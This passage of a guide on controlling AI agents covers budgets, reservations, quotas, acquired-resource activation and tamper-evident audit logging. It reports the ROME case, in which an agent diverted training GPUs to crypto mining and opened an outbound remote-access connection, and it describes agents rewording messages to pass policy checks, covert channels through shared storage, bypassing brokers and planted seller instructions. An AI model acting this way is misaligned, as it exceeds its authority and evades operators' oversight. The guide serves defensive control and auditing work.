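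The usual solution is a *reservation*, which sets money aside before a payment so that no other payment can use it. The ledger checks the balance and sets the money aside without handling any other request in between. The first sub-agent reserves $60, which leaves $40, and the ledger refuses the other four. Both AESP and Provable Authority include reservations. AESP also counts everything a sub-agent spends against its parent's budget, so an agent can't get more money by creating more sub-agents.

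The operator could instead divide the money in advance and give each sub-agent $20. This is safe even if the sub-agents can't communicate. But none of them could make a $60 purchase, and an idle sub-agent would hold money that another one needs.

No system can avoid this trade-off completely. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Two agents share enough money for one payment and then lose contact with each other. If each must be able to spend the money without waiting, each will approve a request it receives, because it can't tell whether the other has received one too. If both receive requests, both pay. Agents that lose contact can therefore safely spend only money that was divided between them beforehand.

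Waiting for a central ledger does little harm to the dataset agent's work, so reservation suits it better than dividing the money in advance. An operator whose agents have unreliable connections may have to divide the money in advance and accept that some will go unused.

Zhu and Wang cite an earlier project, Token Budgets, that documented 63 budget overruns in live systems. That count doesn't show how common overruns are or how many came from simultaneous spending.

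### Settlement and the lost reply

When a payment goes well, the process is short:

1. The agent asks to buy records for up to $60, and the ledger reserves $60.
2. The broker sends the payment request with a unique reference number.
3. The payment service charges $52 and returns a signed receipt.
4. The ledger records $52 as spent and makes the other $8 available again. This step is called *settlement*.

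The difficult case is a payment that succeeds but whose reply gets lost. Many programs treat a missing reply as a failure and return the money to the budget after a short wait. The table shows what can happen if an agent with a $100 budget then retries a $60 purchase.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Recorded as spent | Actually charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger reserves $60 and the broker sends the request | $40 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
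| The service charges $60, but the reply gets lost | $40 | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| The ledger gives up waiting and releases the money | $100 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| The agent tries again, and this time the reply arrives | $40 | $0 | $60 | $120 |

The group has paid twice and gone $20 over its budget, while the ledger shows $40 left. A longer wait makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the service might complete the first payment just after the deadline. Until the service replies, the group can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late.

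The ledger should therefore keep the $60 reserved until the payment service confirms either that the payment went through or that it never will. The broker can resend the request under the same reference number, and a service that supports this will return the earlier result instead of charging again. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as a core control and require software to find out what happened to the first payment before sending another.

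The reference number is not enough without the reservation. If the agent makes its second attempt as a new purchase with a new number, the service has no reason to refuse it. A refund can't replace the reservation either, because the seller may refuse it or keep a fee.

This rule can tie up money for a long time, and a misled agent could block the whole budget by starting payments that never finish. The operator should limit how much each agent can have reserved at once and name someone to resolve old reservations.

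### Testing whether a budget holds

Zhu and Wang turn these rules into a system that covers crashes, repeated messages, lost connections and sub-agents that pass money to one another. Every unit of the budget B must be in exactly one of six places:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B.

A is money available to spend, and T is money moving between agents. R is money reserved for requests that haven't been sent, and Q is money for requests whose outcome is unknown. C is money spent. F is money written off because nobody could establish what happened to it. In the lost-reply example, the safe ledger has $40 in A and $60 in Q.

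A ledger can add up even when it doesn't match what was actually charged. In the last row of the table above, $40 available and $60 spent add up to $100, but the service had charged $120. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second requirement, that every real payment must match exactly one ledger entry. Confirmed charges plus the maximum cost of all uncertain payments must never exceed B.

The paper proves that its system meets both requirements under nine assumptions. In the main test, software explored every possible sequence of events in a model with only two units of budget and two actors, and found no violation in 16,592 distinct states. When Zhu and Wang changed the rules to release money after a timeout, the same software quickly found a sequence that exceeded the budget.

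They also built a working version with two databases and ran it through ten scenarios, deliberately killing its processes nine times. A separate program checked the records and found no violations. In an eleventh scenario, where the system released money after a timeout, the checking program detected the overspend.

These tests support the design but provide little evidence about how it would work in ordinary use. The experiments used scripted decisions instead of a live AI model, involved no real payment company, and didn't test transfers of money between agents' separate ledgers. Both researchers work for Accentrust, which develops technology for controlling agents. They haven't released the test software, so others can't yet repeat the results.

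An operator can check four of the nine assumptions fairly easily:

- The agent has no way to pay except through the controlled route.
- The payment service recognises repeated requests and can refuse outdated ones.
- The service never charges more than the reserved amount.
- The service eventually gives a truthful and final answer, or the money stays reserved.

The other five concern the software. Nobody can forge a grant, the system issues each grant only once, and the database never saves half a change. The software also has to identify correctly what each request will do and pass on its details unchanged.

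The limit on charges is probably the hardest to meet. If a seller reveals the price only after the purchase and can charge more than the buyer reserved, the buyer's software cannot guarantee a hard cap. The operator can reserve the highest possible price, buy in small prepaid portions, or ask the seller to enforce a limit. Otherwise, the operator should call the arrangement monitoring rather than a cap.

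### How payment systems express an agent's authority

An internal ledger can block a payment, but it doesn't show a seller or a bank that the agent was authorized to make one. Several new payment systems try to provide that evidence.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed *mandates*, which are digital records of what the buyer has authorised. One mandate covers the checkout and another the payment. If someone changes the details after signing, the signature no longer matches.

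The mandates can't show whether the agent chose well. Suppose the group asks a shopping agent for the cheapest suitable weather data. A seller hides an instruction in its product description, and the agent picks the seller's $18 dataset over an equally good one for $6. The mandate correctly records an $18 purchase, every signature is valid, and the payment is within a $20 limit.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) built the version of AP2 in which a person is present during the purchase, with separate agents for the shopper, merchant, payment details and payment processing. It warns that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. The title of a later paper, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), describes the same gap. An unattended agent is probably more exposed, since nobody is there to question a strange choice.

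The broadest of the three, *Beyond the Mandate* by Aviv and colleagues (2026), covers version 0.2 of the protocol. Earlier work had found that attackers could reuse valid payment messages or plant instructions in version 0.1. Version 0.2 fixes some of these problems but adds features that needed a new analysis. The researchers found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built a test system that covered all five possible arrangements. Their five demonstrations on it covered all eight threats that the study rated high-risk, along with defences against them. The results show that the attacks deserve attention, but the study did not measure how often they would succeed against a real shop.

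The x402 protocol, which Coinbase started, is much simpler. An agent requests a file or a service, and the server replies with the standard web code 402 ("payment required") and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes these as payments in stablecoins, digital currencies meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar. The agent doesn't need an existing account with the seller. But since each request is a separate purchase, something outside the protocol, usually the agent's wallet, has to track the total.

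OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is closer to an ordinary online checkout. The buyer's side gives the seller a payment token that works only with that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller never receives the card details. Mao and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated protocol from a company called Virtuals.

| System | What it can prove or enforce | What it leaves open |
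|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Nobody changed the purchase details after signing | Whether someone misled the agent before signing |
| x402 | The agent paid for a particular request | Whether the price was fair, and how much the agent has spent in total |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The token works for one seller, up to a set amount | Whether the buyer wanted the item, and how many tokens the agent can get |
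| Machine Payments Protocol | The payment belongs to one exact request; a deposit can cover a series of small payments | Whether the agent needed the service |
| Wallet with session limits | No session can exceed its limit | How many sessions the agent can start |

The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payment network Tempo, uses the same HTTP status code as x402. For repeated small purchases, the buyer can put money into a deposit and sign vouchers against it, so the deposit should limit what the session can cost. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues considered the protocol the most mature of the systems they compared, while AP2 had no widely adopted implementation. They conclude that no system they examined protects the whole path from the agent's reasoning to the final payment.

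Session limits on wallets, such as those Coinbase offers, don't cap total spending if the agent can open new sessions. If each session may spend $50 and the agent can open ten, it can spend $500. The operator needs to set a total across all sessions or prevent the agent from opening new ones. The simplest total is the wallet's balance. A wallet that holds $600 can't lose more than that unless it allows borrowing or is refilled automatically.

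Provable Authority puts separate software between the agent's proposal and the payment. The software checks who is acting, who gave the agent its authority, whether current rules allow the purchase, and whether enough money is available. It then reserves the money and issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. If someone changes the recipient's bank account after approval, the payment fails because the details no longer match.

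This design protects better against changes made after approval than against bad choices made before it. Blackburn and colleagues, all executives at ChainIT, illustrate it with a scenario rather than an experiment. The wider principle is still sound, because a person's approval protects very little if the software can change the amount or recipient afterwards.

### Who pays for a disputed purchase

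If an agent buys something its operator didn't want, the outcome under payment law depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment, not on whether the purchase was sensible. The signed records that make agent payments more secure can therefore make it harder to get the money back.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is unclear how this exception applies. A bank could still argue that a customer who connected an agent to an account authorised the agent's purchases. The research group couldn't rely on Regulation E in any case, because it covers only consumer accounts.

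Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. If the payer denies consenting, a record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. A customer might therefore find it easier to argue that an agent exceeded its limits, but a signed mandate covering the purchase would weaken that argument. Payment companies and their business customers can agree to waive some of these protections.

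A card company's dispute process or the seller's return policy may help where the law doesn't. There is normally no comparable way to reverse a stablecoin payment, which is a good reason to keep balances small.

An operator may not be able to recover a loss from the company that made the model or the tool. Mao and colleagues point out that responsibility is hard to assign when the model, agent software, tools and final system come from different companies. In Gong's view, the legal principal is still a person or an institution, even when software carries out the action. An operator should therefore plan on bearing the loss, but keep the receipt and a record of the grant and the limits in force at the time, in case it can recover some of the money.

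### The dataset agent's budget

The research group doesn't need any of the new payment systems, because its agent has no wallet and buys from only two companies. Its main difficulty is that neither company can see what the other has charged. If the group set a $600 cap with each company, the agent could spend $1,200 without exceeding either cap. The group therefore has to divide its $600 budget between them in advance.

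| | Data company | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap | $450 | $150 |
| Daily cap | $15 | $5 |
| How the cap works | The broker reserves the price of each download; the company blocks anything beyond the paid allowance | The scheduling software starts one machine a day, with a fixed size and running time |
| If a reply gets lost | The broker counts the download as paid for until the company confirms otherwise | The software checks whether the first machine exists before starting another |
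| Alert | $12 in one day | $4 in one day |

If each download costs 50 cents, the data company's daily cap allows 30 downloads. The broker can enforce that number directly, which is easier than waiting for the company's bill. The group should also send the broker two simultaneous requests when there is enough money for only one, and check that it refuses one of them. They should then cut the connection just after a request goes out and check that the broker keeps the money reserved.

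If the agent develops a fault on Friday morning and nobody stops it before Monday's run, it can spend $20 a day for three days, or $60. With only the monthly caps, it could spend the whole $600 on Friday.

The daily caps add up to $620 in a 31-day month, so an agent that used its full allowance every day would have no money left for the last update. The group can accept a late dataset or raise the monthly total to $620, but a person should decide which before the month begins. The agent should not be able to move money from one company's share to the other's or raise either cap.

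## Limiting compute, storage and what the agent acquires

The research group's budget limits how much the dataset agent can spend, but not what it can do with the machines and files it pays for. A cheap machine can still send data anywhere on the internet, and a tiny file can carry a planted instruction into the next run. The group therefore also needs limits on compute and storage, and a rule for anything new the agent acquires.

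### Quotas on machines

Suppose the dataset job runs on a machine that costs $2 an hour. Ten minutes of work costs about 33 cents, but if nobody stops the machine, it costs $48 a day, nearly ten times the $5 a day the group budgets for its cloud company.

A rule that allows one new machine a day doesn't solve this, because the machines from earlier days may still be running. After 30 days the group would have 30 machines and would owe for

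1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465

machine-days, or $22,320. The quota should therefore also limit how many machines can exist at once. If the agent may run at most n machines at a time, each costing at most p per hour, for at most t hours a day in total, its daily bill for machines can't exceed n × p × t. With one machine, $2 an hour and 20 minutes, that is 67 cents. The size limit keeps p low, since the largest machines for AI work cost many times more than an ordinary one.

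Cloud companies often apply quotas separately to each region, meaning a set of data centres in one part of the world. If an account can use 20 regions, a quota of one machine per region permits 20 machines. Blocking every region except the one the group uses limits the total to one machine and leaves only one region to check for forgotten machines.

The shutdown timer has to run outside the machine, because a program with administrator rights could cancel a timer inside it. The group's scheduling software starts the machine, so it can also delete the machine after 20 minutes, whether or not the job has finished. Deleting the machine is better than switching it off, because cloud companies usually keep charging for the disk of a machine that is off. A forced shutdown can interrupt the agent while it is writing, so the job should mark a new version as complete only as its last step.

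An operator with several agents also needs a separate quota for each, or one agent can use up the whole account's allowance. Amazon Web Services' *Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends separate computing environments for important agents and background agents. It also recommends tracking how much each agent uses the AI model, because the agents share that capacity. When demand gets too high, software can automatically deny tools to the less important agents. AWS sells the services it recommends, and its main aim is to keep systems responsive, but the same separation limits how much a faulty agent can disrupt the others.

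### The ROME mining case

Quotas limit how much computing power an agent gets, but not how the agent uses it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes an agent that used computing power for something nobody had approved. The developers were training the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The cloud firewall flagged the training servers for trying to reach internal systems and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

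The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started these actions itself. It had diverted some of the graphics processors provided for training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it had opened a connection that could have let someone control the machine from an outside computer.

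No prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The developers interpret the logs as showing a side effect of reinforcement learning. They don't report how long the mining lasted or how much processor time it used. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* relies on the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the case.

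A spending cap would not have stopped the mining, because the agent bought nothing. A quota on machines would only have limited its scale, because the processors were already assigned to the training. The dataset agent could divert at most 20 minutes a day, worth 67 cents.

Network limits would have helped more, because mining earns nothing without a connection to the outside. Many operators block incoming connections but let a machine contact any address. ROME's connection to the outside computer was opened from inside, and such a connection can get around a filter on incoming traffic. It is safer to block outgoing connections as well, except to a short list of services the job needs.

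The developers also built training tasks with hidden security traps and added examples of safe behaviour. Training on these may make the model safer, but an operator who rents a model usually can't retrain it.

### Storage between runs

The simplest way to separate runs is to give each one an empty disk and delete the disk afterwards, which also deletes any planted file. However, a saved machine image, a copy used to start later machines, can bring the file back. The system that hosted ROME's training environments can save a stopped environment this way. An operator should therefore build images from known files rather than from machines an agent has used.

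Some agents also keep notes on purpose. According to *Let It Flow*, the software around ROME maintains a to-do file that the agent can read and update across sessions.

The operator can grant reading, adding, overwriting and deleting as separate rights for files that have to last. The dataset agent needs to read the previous version and add a new one. It doesn't need to change or delete old versions, and without those rights a faulty run can at worst add a bad version next to the good ones. Withholding the right to read a file also prevents the agent from leaking it.

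Deleting files early removes planted instructions and saves money, but it also removes old versions needed for investigations and backups. The group can avoid that loss by keeping copies where the agent can't read them. If the dataset is 20 gigabytes, a full copy from each of the last 90 days takes up 1,800 gigabytes. Storing them costs $36 a month at two cents per gigabyte, which fits within the cloud company's $150.

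Any storage that one run can write to and another can read is a communication channel, whatever its intended purpose. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a store meant for software packages. The dataset agent needs such a channel because each run has to read what the previous run produced.

A strict file format narrows the channel but doesn't close it. An access key of 40 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, contains

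40 × log₂ 64 = 240 bits

of information. A run that could only mark records as checked or unchecked could therefore pass on the whole key using 240 records. An ordinary mistake or a planted comment is very unlikely to use a code like this, so a strict format is still worthwhile. But when runs must not cooperate at all, as in a security test, they need separate storage.

### Why approving a purchase isn't enough

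Quotas apply to the resources an operator knows about. An *acquired resource* is an account, key, machine, service or another agent that the agent obtains while working. In approving a purchase, the operator decides what the agent may pay. *Activation* is the separate decision that the agent may use what it receives.

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper on acquired resources uses three examples to show why these decisions differ. Two are already familiar: the $20 machine that comes with administrator rights, and the four free workers that an agent enrols under four aliases although its grant allows only one. In the third, an agent gets a refund for a purchase, but the key that came with the purchase keeps working. If the agent spends the refund on another key, it has two working keys and has paid for one.

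Checking only the payment can't reveal the administrator rights. If the same transaction record, including the price, order and receipt, can accompany either a harmless machine or a dangerous one, a rule based only on that record must accept both or refuse both. Someone has to examine what arrived, or the seller has to guarantee beforehand that it can't exceed certain limits.

### From proposal to activation

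Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps. For the $20 machine, they work like this:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for one read-only machine for up to $20. The broker checks the request against the grant and records what it expects to receive.
2. **Reserve.** The ledger sets the $20 aside.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves a record of the order and sends it to the cloud company with a reference number.
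4. **Quarantine.** The cloud company creates the machine. The broker keeps its credential in a vault, so the agent can't use the machine yet.
5. **Resolve.** Software asks the cloud company what the machine can actually do, including which identity it has, what it can connect to and whether it can pass on access. It doesn't rely on the product description.
6. **Activate.** The broker compares these powers with the grant, taking into account everything else the agent already has. If they fit, the agent receives a reference that it can use to request operations through the broker.

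If the cloud company doesn't disclose something important in step 5, the software has to assume the machine has the widest possible access or leave it in quarantine. The broker repeats the checks at activation, in case the machine has changed since step 5. Each later use needs its own single-use permit. If an order times out and the machine appears an hour later, the machine also goes into quarantine.

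The table shows how the process handles the three examples.

| Example | What a payment check finds | What happens at activation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with administrator rights | A correct $20 order | The actual rights exceed the grant, so the machine stays in quarantine |
| Four free workers | No payment at all | The first becomes active; the other three would exceed the limit of one |
| Refunded key | The money is back in the budget | The old key still counts as active, so a limit of one key blocks the second |

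A refunded key stops counting toward the agent's limit only when there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it any more. It isn't enough for the agent to say so or to delete its own copy. For this reason, the system keeps separate records of whether the operator has paid for a resource, whether it has arrived and whether the agent may use it. An operator can do the same in a spreadsheet with three columns.

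Quarantine works differently for each kind of resource. The broker can keep a key in its vault, but a machine has to start switched off, without a network route, or behind a gateway. Even if the broker refuses to activate the $20 machine, the operator has still paid for it, and someone has to delete or return it.

### How well the system worked in tests

Zhu and Wang wrote 60 test traces (scripted sequences of events) covering paid services, request allowances, computing environments, credentials and additional agents. The system accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, five during delivery and ten only when the agent tried to use the resource, so a single check at activation would have missed those ten.

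Six simpler checks, which used only details such as the price or the credential's scope, accepted all 60 traces. The researchers had designed every trace to pass those checks, so this result doesn't show how often existing systems fail.

Another test combined parts of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with real containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The two benign cases finished normally, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised container start. Six of the unsafe cases failed before the system created a container. In the other ten, the container already existed, so a system that treated creation as permission to start would have started it.

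These results show that the design can work as described, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Zhu and Wang built both the system and the test cases, scripts rather than a live model chose the agents' actions, and everything ran locally without a cloud provider. All the checks together took about two milliseconds for a typical trace, but this excludes network and permanent storage delays, which would probably account for most of the total.

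### When the agent can bypass the broker

The researchers' proofs assume that every acquisition and every later use passes through the broker. The setup they tested excludes ordinary command lines, direct network access and unregistered tool servers. Many coding agents have a command line, and the dataset agent runs programs it has just written. If such a program had an open internet connection, it could create a free account on a website without leaving a record in the broker.

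An operator can make the assumption more realistic by letting the agent's machine connect only to the broker and a few necessary services, so that its programs can't sign up elsewhere. Sellers that send keys straight to the buyer are harder to handle, so a person should make those purchases unless a gateway can block the key until activation.

The example with the four free workers also assumes that the system can recognise all four aliases as the same agent. If the agent used four email addresses and nobody can link them, the limit of one doesn't work. It is therefore safer to stop the agent from registering accounts and let the broker register them all under one name.

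Inside a cloud account, the operator has some protection even if the agent bypasses the broker, because the cloud company applies its own rules to every request.

### Attaching an identity to a machine

A rented machine can have its own identity, with different permissions from whoever started it. Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* explains that programs on the machine can use this identity automatically. An agent that can start a machine and choose its identity can therefore gain permissions it was never given directly.

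AWS and Google Cloud treat starting a machine and attaching an identity to it as separate permissions. In AWS's example, a user called Alice isn't allowed to access stored files, but if she can give a service a role (a set of permissions) that includes those files, the service can access them on her behalf. Google's equivalent of a role is a service account, and creating a machine with one attached requires permission to act as that account as well as permission to create the machine (*Roles for service account authentication*).

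| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to attach an identity | PassRole | actAs |
| How an operator can narrow it | List the roles the agent may attach and the services that may receive them | Give the permission only for particular service accounts |
| Main trap | A permission that covers every role | A default service account with broad rights |

On AWS, an administrator who doesn't want to list roles individually may let the agent attach any role. AWS advises against this in most cases, because the agent could then attach a role much stronger than its own. Attaching a role also isn't logged separately, so an auditor has to look for it in the record of the machine's creation. An agent might also change the role of a machine that is already running. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* lists separate permissions for this, and an operator should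 withhold them too.

An easy mistake on Google Cloud is to give an agent a default service account. Google Cloud warns that these accounts automatically receive the Editor role, which lets them change most things in a project. Permission to attach a service account to a machine doesn't by itself let a user create credentials for that account. This offers little protection if an agent can write a program that runs on the machine, because the program can obtain the credentials there. Google Cloud also acknowledges that some of its services used to let people attach service accounts they had no permission to use.

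With either company, a carefully limited permission would prevent the $20 machine from coming with administrator rights. AWS also lets an organisation set limits across all its accounts, including on attaching roles. But these rules don't track the number of free workers, detect that a refunded key still works, or cover accounts with other companies. An operator still needs a separate activation decision for those cases.

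### Limits on creating further agents

Further agents can multiply faster than other acquired resources, because each one may create more. If every agent may create three others and the chain may be three steps long, a single agent can grow into

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40

agents. A limit on how many each agent may create is therefore too weak on its own. The operator should also cap the length of the chain and the total number of agents that are active at once, including all descendants.

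Zhu and Wang's design supports all of these limits. The broker withholds a new agent's address and credentials until activation, so other agents can't give it work before then. A new grant doesn't reset the count of agents. If the rules allow one further agent, the total is still one even if the operator issues a second grant under the same policy to the same controlling party.

An agent may be able to run a copy of itself without acquiring anything. A program on its existing machine could send its own requests to the AI model and act on the answers. This wouldn't show up as a new machine or account, so the operator also needs a cap on the agent's model use.

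These limits can slow large jobs that benefit from many agents. The operator could raise the total for such a job and restore the lower limit afterwards. The dataset agent's work takes one agent ten minutes, so its limit on further agents is zero.

### The dataset agent's quotas and its rule for new resources

The group rents the AI model through its cloud company, so the cloud budget covers it too. The agent gets the following limits.

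| Resource | Limit | Where the group sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One at a time and one start a day, with a fixed size and region | Scheduling software and cloud account |
| Running time | 20 minutes, followed by deletion | Scheduling software |
| Machine identity | Proves which job is running and permits nothing else | Cloud account |
| Network | Outgoing connections only to the broker, the AI model and the authorisation, storage and publishing services | Cloud firewall |
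| Model use | Twice the amount of a normal run | Gateway to the model |
| Working files | Deleted with the machine | Scheduling software |
| Dataset folder | Read old versions and add one new version, up to 25 gigabytes | Storage service |
| Notes for the next run | One short form with fixed fields, kept for 30 days | Storage service |
| Backups | No access; kept for 90 days | Separate storage account |
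| Further agents | None | Scheduling software and gateway to the model |

The data manager can test these limits with a harmless job that tries to start a second machine, contact an unlisted website, delete an old version and run for half an hour. Every attempt should fail.

The agent may not obtain new resources. If it needs something it doesn't have, it stops and reports this to the data manager, who can place an order. The agent cannot use the new resource until the data manager has checked what it permits and recorded its purpose, owner and end date.

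Suppose the data company offers a free second key that allows faster downloads. The data manager requests it and stores it in the broker without letting the agent use it. The company's settings show that the key can also change the group's subscription. Although the key is free, the data manager should ask for one that can only download, or do without one. If the group accepts a key and later gives it up, it should treat the key as still working until the data company confirms the cancellation.

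## Auditing what the agent holds and does

The research group has now limited the dataset agent's credentials, money, machines and storage. The group can't assume these limits will still hold in six months, because suppliers change their services, people add permissions in a hurry and software fails. It needs two separate audits, one of what the agent did and one of what it could have done.

### Why a clean record isn't enough

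Suppose the agent runs 30 times in a month, adds 30 versions of the dataset and deletes nothing. An auditor who reads the records will find nothing wrong. But if the storage company has changed its permissions so that anyone who can add files can also delete them, the agent could have deleted the dataset on any of those days.

Zhou and Zhang argue that tests of access control should also count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, because a normal run leaves excess access unused. They write the goal as

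α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The auditor compares the policy that a person approved with the credentials and rules that implement it. The auditor lists every effect that the credentials and rules allow, translates those effects into the terms of the policy, and looks for any that the policy does not permit, such as the deletion of an old version.

Nobody can list every effect of a complicated system, and some tools do things their descriptions leave out, but the group can still test for the effects that would do the most harm. Every three months, and whenever a supplier or the agent's software changes, the data manager should repeat the tests that were done before the first live run. Zhou and Zhang also suggest deliberately causing timeouts, withdrawn permissions and simultaneous requests, since a successful run rarely includes them. The results should separate blocked attempts, which are a reason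 to look at the agent, from completed violations, which mean that the controls failed.

### The inventory

Both audits need a list of what the agent holds. The last column below gives each entry a source that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

| Entry | For the dataset agent | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Data manager, with a named deputy | Staff list |
| Purpose | Publish one update a day | The grant |
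| Credentials | A certificate and two tokens for each run; the key to the paid source, held by the broker | Authorisation server and broker |
| Accounts | The group's cloud account and its data subscription | Both companies' account settings |
| Stores | Dataset folder and a short form for notes | Storage service |
| Machines | One a day, deleted after 20 minutes | Cloud company's list, for every region |
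| Budget | $450 a month for data and $150 for the cloud | Ledger and invoices |
| Expiry | 15 minutes for the run's credentials; none for the key, so the group reviews it every three months | Authorisation server and data company |
| Delegates | None | Authorisation server |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The group can do the same with its inventory each month. If a service lists a key that isn't in the inventory, someone has to explain the key or cancel it. If the inventory lists a machine that the cloud company doesn't, someone has probably made a change without recording it.

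### What to record about each action

When the agent downloads a collection of records, a useful entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 4,817, at 10:04:12 | Whether an entry is missing |
| Agent and run | Dataset agent, run 214 | Which run acted |
| Grant and its version | Grant 3, approved by the data manager | Who authorised the action, and on what terms |
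| Operation and details | Download collection 12 | Whether the grant covers this exact action |
| Decision | Allowed | Whether the controls worked |
| Outcome | Completed, 4,000 records | Whether the action took effect |
| Cost and reference number | $0.50, payment 7731 | Whether the ledger and the invoice agree |

Details that an auditor needs are easy to leave out of a log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also shows that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For instance, if the group's records left out the name of the collection, an auditor could never establish that the agent downloaded only permitted collections.

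Refused requests belong in the record too. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

Longer records may contain the confidential data the group is trying to protect. The group can often store an identifier or a *hash* instead of the content. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.

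### Who should write the record

Most agents run inside a *harness*, the program that calls tools for the model and usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. An AI model made these judgments from the source code, and another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16.

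Logs can lose information without anyone tampering with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as its developers released it. In 19 of 28 runs, the log left out tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected the model's reply, often because it contained several calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. The problem may be rare in other harnesses, but a reader could not identify a faulty log from its contents alone.

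Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models whether anyone had altered them. By majority vote, the human readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One model identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

Checking the agent's log against a second record worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, and fixed rules compared the two. On a new set of runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers had made the alterations themselves, but they had set the rules before the new logs existed.

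Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the second record is necessary. An agent's log could be identical for two months even if, in the second month, the agent also sent a forbidden email and didn't log it. Anyone who has only the log must reach the same verdict for both months, so nobody can use it to show that the agent broke no rules.

The service that carries out an action, or the broker in front of it, should therefore write the main record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for each action, so that a compromised agent can't falsify the record of what it did. This depends on services agreeing to issue receipts. The dataset agent's group can get much of the benefit from the broker's records, the storage service's access log and the data company's download history. These records won't include actions that took another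 route, which is another reason to block the agent's other network connections.

### What tamper-evident logs add

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' requests outside the machine they run on, uses a common method called a hash chain. Each entry n gets a hash calculated from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content:

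hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ).

If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, its content no longer matches its hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so to hide the change they would have to recalculate 61 hashes, from entry 40 to entry 100. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, a computer can do that in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log. The operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that person can't change, because a rewritten chain would no longer match the copy.

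Nian and colleagues found that checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, or less than two seconds for a run with 200 operations. The method also lets operators delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase the content of old entries and still verify the chain, because the hashes cover a digest of the content.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider, then made the agent omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28. A supplier who offers "tamper-proof logs" therefore hasn't shown that the logs are accurate or complete, and a buyer should also ask which record the agent doesn't write.

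Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, so for now operators can choose whether to use it. According to Zhao, these duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

### The agencies' logging advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to produce comprehensive logs by default, with a single log for everything that agents send each other. Logs should cover tool calls, use of memory, decisions and changes to identities or permissions. The agencies advise running agents in isolated environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports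 with system logs.

The guidance acknowledges that auditing agents is difficult. Long chains of reasoning produce very large and repetitive logs, tools may act outside the monitored system, and an agent may start other agents that its operator doesn't see. The guidance suggests storage-efficient logging and reviewing high-risk incidents first, such as actions that a person refused. A small group could keep the broker's short entries for years and the agent's lengthy reasoning for a few weeks.

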